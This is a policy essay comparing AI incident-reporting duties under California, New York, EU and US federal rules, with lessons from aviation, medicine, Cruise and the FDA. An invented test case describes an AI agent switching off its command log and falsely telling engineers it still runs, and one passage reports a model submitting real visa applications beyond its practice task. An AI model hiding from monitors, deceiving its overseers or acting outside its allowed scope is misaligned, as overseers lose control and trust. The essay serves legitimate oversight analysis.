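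The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can demand information from companies. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating both companies for possible violations and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month.

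These subpoenas could uncover much more than a short report to California, but they do not create a duty to report. The FTC must first suspect something and know what to ask for, and it normally keeps the answers confidential unless it brings a case. Merken and Scarcella note that a company could break the law by hiding known dangers or making false claims about its safeguards. A company that makes no claims about its safeguards is harder to accuse of deception.

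The Justice Department does not plan to fill the gap either. In guidance on 3 December, it told companies that existing criminal law applies to AI but that the department will not be a "general regulator" of the technology (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

### Two test cases

Two invented cases show how these duties work. In the first, an AI agent repairing software inside a laboratory switches off the log that records its commands and tells the engineers that the log is still running. The engineers catch the deception, and nobody is harmed. In the second, an adult dies by suicide after months of conversations with a popular chatbot, and the family sends the conversations to the company.

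| Duty | Agent deceives its developer, no harm | Chatbot linked to one death |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Perhaps | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Perhaps | Almost certainly not |
| EU, high-risk systems, once the rules apply | No | No, for an ordinary chatbot |
| EU, most capable models | No | Probably |
| Vehicle crash order | No | No |
| SEC cybersecurity rule | Very unlikely | No |
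| Data-breach laws | No | No |
| FTC | Only if it asks | Only if it asks |

#### The agent that deceived its developer

In the first case, whether California requires a report depends on why the engineers were running the test. If they designed it to see whether the agent would deceive them, they don't have to report the result. This exception is sensible, because developers run many such tests and might make them easier to pass if they had to report every alarming result to the state.

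If the agent was doing an ordinary task, the company has to decide whether the agent's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. One engineer might argue that a catastrophe would start with an agent hiding from its monitors, while another might say that this agent was only taking a shortcut in a routine repair. Both views are reasonable, and the company can choose the second knowing that nobody outside has seen the evidence.

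In the EU, the company would have no incident to report, since nobody suffered harm. If it had signed the code of practice and wanted to release the model in Europe, it would have to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and test results, which might include the deception.

Merken and Scarcella say the main gap in US law is that a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a special rule for its industry. They do not mention SB 53's category for deceptive models, which narrows the gap a little, but reports under that category are confidential, so the public would still not be told.

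#### The chatbot linked to a death

The second case falls far below California's threshold of 50 deaths. The only other category that might apply is loss of control, which SB 53 does not define. A court would probably not apply it to a chatbot that answers its user in the company's own app, because the chatbot is working more or less as intended, even if its answers are terrible.

The EU's duty fits much better, because a serious incident includes a death that a model *indirectly* led to. A company that had signed the code would have ten days to report such a death. The company could still deny that its model contributed, as OpenAI did after Adam Raine's death. Article 55 does not specify where the death must have happened, so it is unclear whether the AI Office would expect a report about a user in Texas.

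California may therefore require a report on a test that hurt nobody but not on a death, and the EU does the opposite. California's legislators wanted early warning of catastrophes, while the EU's incident rules grew out of product-safety law. When a death is linked to a chatbot, almost certainly no American authority has a report of it on file.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies that run companion chatbots to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The office will publish the data, which could give researchers a useful measure of how often users are in distress. Companies will not have to count the users who died.

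In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, writes that one reason for the gap is that regulators have no tradition of treating software's outputs as products whose harms a government body must track. The US government collects reports on bad reactions to medicines and on dangerous household goods, but has never done the same for what a computer program tells its user.

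### What the White House has asked for

In October 2026, the Trump administration began telling AI companies to report incidents, without a new law requiring it. The immediate cause was another disclosure by Anthropic. According to Hoefer, one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there between May and August.

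The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its members, the defence official Emil Michael, is to design a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents to the government.

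A company that ignored the warning would not have broken a reporting law, but it might lose favour with the White House, which is a threat to any business that wants federal contracts. By mid-November the tone had softened. According to a blog post by the software company Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for incidents they report voluntarily. The post is weak evidence, and the details need confirmation.

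Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance the day after the October meeting. Hoefer explains that it covers "control incidents", in which an agent compromises its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. The guidance applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, and it also covers near misses. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and find the root cause.

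This definition fits the case of the agent that switched off its log much better than California's does. The engineers would only have to decide whether the agent had taken a significant action without instructions and undermined their controls, without guessing whether the episode made a catastrophe more likely. The agent had plainly done both, but the engineers could still decide not to report it.

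The guidance sends information to the government, not to the public. An earlier federal framework had the same weakness. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to disclose real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released. The White House also planned to keep the framework secret.

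### Bills in Congress

Two House bills from June 2026 differ on whether to require reporting. H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary reporting programme. H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make reporting compulsory.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), offered by Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, would replace the bill's text. Under the amendment, NIST would bring together companies, researchers and campaign groups to agree on definitions, and set up a national database of AI "flaws". The amendment defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not any harm follows. NIST would also consult on whether to track incidents,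 and report to Congress within three years.

H.R. 9477, a bill sponsored by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. These include attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist being shut down. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Moran describes the bill as an early-warning system. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports a maximum fine of $2 million.

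H.R. 9477 would probably cover the first test case, since the agent evaded oversight. H.R. 9333 would allow but not require the developer to record the same behaviour in a national database. Neither bill seems designed for the second case, because a chatbot can contribute to a death without evading anyone's control.

After eight years of running a database that depends on voluntary contributions, McGregor writes that companies have not shared incidents as hoped, because a written record of harm can help people sue them. McGregor still supports H.R. 9333's voluntary start, and recommends that governments begin with security incidents, where companies are used to sharing information. This is politically realistic, but it would delay reporting of the cases in which companies have the most to hide, and the bill as written gives them no new reason to report incidents.

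Compulsory reporting intensifies the same fear. Hoefer warns that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next accident. Companies also object to following several sets of rules at once. Wiley describes New York's law as another state standard, in tension with the administration's wish for a single federal one. This objection is weaker for incident reports than for most rules, because New York and California require the same four facts. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead, once one exists.

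Neither bill appears close to becoming law. H.R. 9477 had only reached the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). In mid-September, Merken and Scarcella still found no general federal system for reporting dangerous AI behaviour. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a separate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), to improve the tracking of AI safety and security incidents. Mondaq describes another proposal, which would create a reporting programme for AI in the Defense Department.

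## Could mandatory incident reporting replace lawsuits, leaks and journalism?

A good reporting law could provide much of the evidence on AI failures that now comes from lawsuits, leaks and journalism. A company would report each serious failure to an authority within days and attach the logs, and the authority would warn everyone else. According to McGregor, the main obstacle is that an honest report could lose the company a lawsuit.

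### Do lawsuits stop companies from keeping records?

McGregor thinks the companies best placed to write a detailed account of a harm and its cause are also the most reluctant to do so, because the account would be as useful to a plaintiff as to an engineer. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

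The best evidence for this argument comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators about what companies do after a cyberattack. About half of the 23 lawyers normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

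Many of the lawyers blamed recent court rulings that had made it harder to keep such reports from plaintiffs. One estimated from memory that about 75% of cases had ended with a written report before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, compared with at most 25% now. Investigators also said that reports had become rarer.

Lawyers were most eager to avoid a written report when the company had behaved badly, so records are most likely to be missing for the incidents that could teach the most. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, but investigators complained that it gets lost when staff leave and that a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is too long to read aloud. The researchers did not measure whether companies without a report later suffered more attacks.

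The evidence from medicine is less favourable to McGregor's argument. Doctors report far fewer errors than they make, and in one study of three hospitals known for their safety work, voluntary reporting missed 90% of the events that harmed patients. *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Schwartz, 2013) cites several findings against the obvious explanation, fear of lawsuits. Doctors in rarely sued specialities report no more than others. In New Zealand, which compensates patients regardless of fault, doctors fail to report almost as often as in the US. A 2003 survey of the 50 US states found that keeping reports confidential made little difference to reporting.

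On the other side, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from legal discovery. But the survey measured stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than actual reporting behavior.

The two fields probably differ because different people decide what to write. A nurse who does not report a wrong dose may be short of time or afraid of a manager. After a cyberattack, the decision often belongs to a lawyer who is already thinking about the lawsuit. Serious AI failures are more like cyberattacks, since they can be very expensive and lawyers get involved early.

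McGregor is therefore probably right about written analyses, such as an engineer's explanation of why a chatbot encouraged a suicide. The argument applies less to the conversations themselves, which companies often store anyway and must preserve once they expect a lawsuit.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would also give lawyers control of the record. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers with such control often keep the findings from the people who need them.

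### Do lawsuits make organisations learn?

Organisations can also discover their own failures through lawsuits. Schwartz surveyed 413 people, mostly from hospitals, who manage legal risk and patient safety, and held 35 longer interviews. In the survey, 58% said that more than a tenth of the legal claims against their hospital concerned alleged negligence they had not known about.

These claims often concerned missed diagnoses. One interviewee described a doctor who misread a patient's X-ray as normal. Nobody filed an incident report, because nobody knew about the error. The patient returned three years later with lung cancer. At one Boston hospital, errors of diagnosis and treatment made up almost 25% of malpractice claims but only 1.1% of the entries in the hospital's own reporting system.

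An AI company could miss a failure in the same way. If a chatbot tells someone that a dangerous lump is harmless, the user may say thank you and leave, and the company's records will show a satisfied customer. A law requiring companies to report the incidents they discover would not bring this kind of failure to light.

Only about 8% of the people Schwartz contacted answered the survey, and those who value lawsuits as a source of information may have been more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence that some hospitals learn from being sued, but weaker evidence of how many do.

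Police departments could also learn from lawsuits, but mostly don't. Schwartz found in *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* that officials rarely have much useful information about lawsuits against their officers, and that some departments systematically ignore the information they have. In *Introspection Through Litigation*, Schwartz (2015) suggests that an organisation learns from lawsuits only if it wants to improve, believes that lawsuits contain useful information, and has staff who can study them. Most hospitals meet these conditions, but a police chief might see a rise in lawsuits over unlawful stops as a sign that officers are working hard.

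The few police departments that study lawsuits have ways to correct for evidence that is one-sided and slow to arrive. They compare it with other information and bring in independent auditors (Schwartz 2012, *What Police Learn from Lawsuits*). *Monell's Untapped Potential* (Schwartz 2025) proposes that plaintiffs sue cities whose police departments disregard earlier lawsuits, to give those departments a reason to study them.

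Large AI developers have the staff and money to learn from lawsuits, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do. Character.AI, for example, announced protections for minors on the day Megan Garcia sued it, which could have been a lesson learned or damage control.

### How other fields protect reports

If liability discourages people from keeping honest records, the obvious remedy is to protect those records from liability. Aviation, accident investigation and medicine all do this, but each protects different things and so keeps different kinds of information from the public.

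#### Confidential reports in aviation

Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else who notices a danger in US aviation have been able to report it to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can punish pilots, funds the reporting system but does not run it.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA can use the strip to ask the reporter questions, then stamps it and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached this confidentiality under NASA's management.

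Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and reports it. If the FAA finds out from another source, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The pilot did not break the rule deliberately.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
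- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The protection for reporters is much narrower than general immunity, because NASA passes reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name still on them. NASA forbids its analysts to work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

The public does not get the names and usually cannot check a story with the people involved. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of the reports enter the database. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the reports to calculate how often a mistake happens.

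The system has received more than two million reports, but copying it is hard. Wei and Heim describe a similar NASA-run programme for US railways, which only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022. They doubt AI companies would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

The aviation system's waiver protects the individual pilot, but it does not protect the airline from a passenger's lawsuit. A similar system for AI would protect an OpenAI engineer who reports an unsafe test, a protection many insiders have lacked, but it would not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit by a bereaved family. NASA, which runs the aviation system, describes confidential reports in its *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* as a complement to compulsory and statistical data, not a replacement.

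#### Reports by accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents but does not regulate anyone. It publishes its conclusions, but under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, nobody suing for damages over an accident can use any part of the board's report on it as evidence.

The ban covers the board's own report, including its finding of probable cause. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the ban does not cover factual reports by the board's investigators. A plaintiff could therefore show a jury the investigators' measurements of a cracked rotor blade, but not the board's conclusion that the crack caused the crash.

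Courts can find it hard to separate a board's report from the facts gathered in its investigation. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a federal court excluding an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The other side had argued that factual information from an investigation is admissible.

The public loses very little under this arrangement, because anyone can read the report. But victims have to pay experts to prove a cause that the government may already have identified.

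The law treats cockpit recordings more cautiously. A judge can let the two sides in a lawsuit have an unpublished recording if they need it for a fair trial, but must forbid them to use it for anything else. The same rule might suit chatbot conversations, which can be just as private. The law also deters people from hiding evidence, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed aircraft without authority.

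#### Privileged reports in medicine

American hospitals get broader protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. If a hospital prepares an analysis of an error for an approved patient-safety organisation, nobody can demand that analysis in discovery or use it in court, with narrow exceptions. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical records.

The public gives up the most here. An injured patient may never learn that the hospital investigated the error and found its cause. Hospitals also have a reason to claim the protection for as many records as possible. One Florida hospital claimed it for incident reports that state law already required, and the state's supreme court rejected the claim in 2017.

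It is unclear how much candour the public gets in return for legal protection. Hospital staff whom Schwartz interviewed said this protection was one reason their hospitals had begun to discuss errors more openly. But that is hard to reconcile with the finding that confidentiality made little difference to how many errors doctors reported.

Of the three arrangements, accident investigation is the best model for AI, because it protects the analysis without hiding the facts. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for cyberattacks. They would keep investigation materials confidential whether or not a lawyer had supervised the investigation, and in exchange require companies to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. A company could then let its engineers write frankly, but could not withhold the logs by including them in the engineers' report.

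### Learning or accountability?

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, medicines and dams. They argue that governments first have to decide whether a system is meant to help people learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them, because it can seldom do both well. The table summarizes their account of how this decision affects the others.

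| Choice | If the aim is learning | If the aim is accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports to whom | Staff, users and companies report to a body that cannot punish them | Companies, victims and other outsiders report to a regulator |
| Which events | Near misses and flaws as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |
| Compulsion | Usually voluntary | Compulsory for companies, with penalties |
| Anonymity | The system hides or removes names where people fear the consequences | The regulator knows which company is reporting, but outside informants may stay anonymous |
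| What happens next | Analysts share warnings and lessons | The regulator audits companies, orders changes or imposes fines |

If a government carelessly combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, it can lose the benefits of both. Few companies would volunteer their near misses to a regulator that might fine them for what they admit. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a country may need separate systems. For AI, a regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious harm, while a body like NASA collected reports of near misses from engineers.

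Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, a system that records only deaths and disasters will miss most of the lessons.

Compulsory reporting can also change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite research finding that identity-theft complaints fell by about 10% where US states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. But the wording of the law matters. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% where states closed this loophole.

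A shorter version of Wei and Heim's paper (2026) lists only China, the EU, California and South Korea as having mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI by November 2025. China's rule makes companies report "illegal content", a requirement that serves censorship as much as safety.

California's reporting system combines accountability and learning awkwardly. It compels companies to report incidents and threatens them with fines, as a system for accountability would, but it keeps the reports secret, as a system for learning might. Companies have a reason to write as little as possible, and other developers get few details to learn from.

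### Two reporting systems that failed

Other industries already have mandatory reporting, and it has sometimes failed. The robotaxi company Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash, and the US medical device regulator kept millions of reports from the public.

#### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal road-safety regulator.

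Cruise later hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. In those meetings, staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video from Cruise only on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video at the first meeting. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, on top of its settlement with the road-safety regulator.

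Regulators, rather than reporters or plaintiffs, caught this lapse, so the case is partly a success for compulsory reporting. Cruise had shown some journalists a version of the video that ended before the dragging. The written reports were misleading, but more than one agency was investigating, and the agencies talked to each other and could demand the video.

They were also lucky that the evidence was easy to understand, since anyone who watches the whole video can see the dragging. But if an AI company leaves something out of a report about an agent's behaviour, an official might have to search thousands of pages of logs to notice. More than 100 people at Cruise could have corrected the account, but none is publicly known to have alerted the regulators.

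#### The hidden medical-device reports

US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Doctors and researchers can search a public database of these reports. In March 2019 Christina Jewett, a reporter at the non-profit newsroom Kaiser Health News, revealed that the FDA had let some manufacturers send their reports to a separate, internal database instead.

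The hidden reports that the FDA released in June 2019 numbered about 5.7 million and went back to 1999. The figure of 1.1 million that often appears in news stories covers only the period from 2016.

In 2016, for example, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. A surgeon who searched the public database would have seen fewer than one in 100 of that year's reports. Even a former head of the FDA told Jewett that he had not known about the programme.

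The programme sensibly let manufacturers summarise familiar problems in batches, so that nobody had to handle thousands of nearly identical reports, but the FDA was wrong to keep the summaries from the public. An AI regulator would also need a way to batch reports. Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular chatbot with even a small error rate can fail thousands of people in much the same way, and they suggest grouping such cases as "variants" of one incident.

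In this case the manufacturers had reported to the regulator, as the law required, but the regulator failed to tell the public. A stricter duty on manufacturers would not have changed that. The programme came to light only when a journalist revealed it, and the FDA ended it within months.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Two AI developers are also trying to make their accounts more trustworthy by letting outsiders work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

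A month later, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Such assessors can find problems that neither a lawsuit nor an incident report would reveal. For example, when METR showed that Anthropic's public risk report had left out important doubts, nobody had an injury to sue over and there was no incident to report. Assessors can also study unreleased models, which the public otherwise learns about mainly from the developer or leaks.

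Anthropic compares the METR staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The examiners tell the public less than METR does, because their reports are normally confidential. But they have much more power, since a bank cannot keep them out or send them away, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there.

A company that grants access can also decide what the assessors examine. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI excluded its own handling of the incident from the scope, though a plaintiff's lawyer would probably have asked about that first. Redactions are a smaller problem if the assessors can say what kind of material is missing and whether it changes their conclusions.

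The companies have some reason to keep these arrangements, because people would ask why they ended them. METR also works at both companies, so it does not depend entirely on either one. But a company is most likely to want the assessors gone when they have found something terrible, which is when the public needs them most. A law could fix this by giving approved assessors a right of access for a set period, with pay that does not come from the company.

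### What reporting does better

Mandatory reporting could be much faster than a lawsuit. A Californian developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the first internal messages from the *New York Times* case became public about 33 months after the complaint. But California's deadline is for telling the state, so a law meant to replace journalism would also have to set a deadline for telling the public.

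Mandatory reporting is also much better for measuring how often failures happen. Only a chatbot company can work out how many of its users discuss suicide and how often its model responds badly. Lawsuits could not produce these figures, but a regulator could require every large company to publish them using the same definitions, so that people could compare the companies and see whether the rates were falling.

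Mandatory reporting is also a better source of evidence on near misses, because they usually give nobody a reason to sue. Leaks reveal a few, but leakers choose the most alarming ones, and engineers need to know about the dull ones as well.

Mandatory reporting should also be better at explaining causes, though current laws make little use of this advantage. A company can compare a failed run with thousands of successful ones, while a plaintiff's expert may see only part of the record. But the "short and plain statement" that California requires will rarely explain why a model deceived its developer. Getting that explanation would take a law that requires companies to submit activity logs and funds people who can read them.

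### What outsiders do better

Lawsuits and leaks are better than mandatory reports at revealing what a company would rather not admit. Few companies would write in an incident report that an executive overruled the safety team to protect the company's image. A plaintiff's lawyer can demand the company's internal messages and question the executive under oath. If the law protects them, insiders can tell a regulator that a report is false.

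Outsiders can also reveal harm that a company has failed to recognise, as the missed diagnoses show. This is especially important for AI because companies and their critics disagree about what counts as a failure. UnitedHealth denies that its algorithm makes coverage decisions. If a reporting law had let the company decide what counted as a failure, the company would probably have had nothing to report.

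Authorities also need scrutiny, as the FDA's hidden reports show. Mandatory reporting is a weak safeguard when the government runs the AI system, because one part of the government would be reporting to another, whereas journalists and researchers don't have those ties.

Lawsuits also compensate victims, such as a family that has lost a child, which incident reports don't do. A government that took away the right to sue in exchange for better reports would have to compensate victims in some other way.

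Mandatory reporting cannot replace lawsuits, leaks and journalism, but it could supply much of the routine evidence that now comes from them. The best arrangement would require companies to hand over logs and other facts, which courts could also use, but would keep their engineers' analysis out of damages suits. Penalties would be harsher for leaving things out than for admitting a failure. Victims would lose some useful evidence, but without this protection many of the analyses might never be written.

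A regulator could test mandatory reporting by checking whether companies had already reported the serious AI failures that lawsuits, leaks and news stories revealed. Researchers have compared sources similarly in aviation, where one study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. If AI companies had reported only 30% of the failures revealed by other sources, the regulator would know that the law needed changing. The test would stop working if a government weakened lawsuits, leaks and journalism as sources because it assumed reporting had made them unnecessary.
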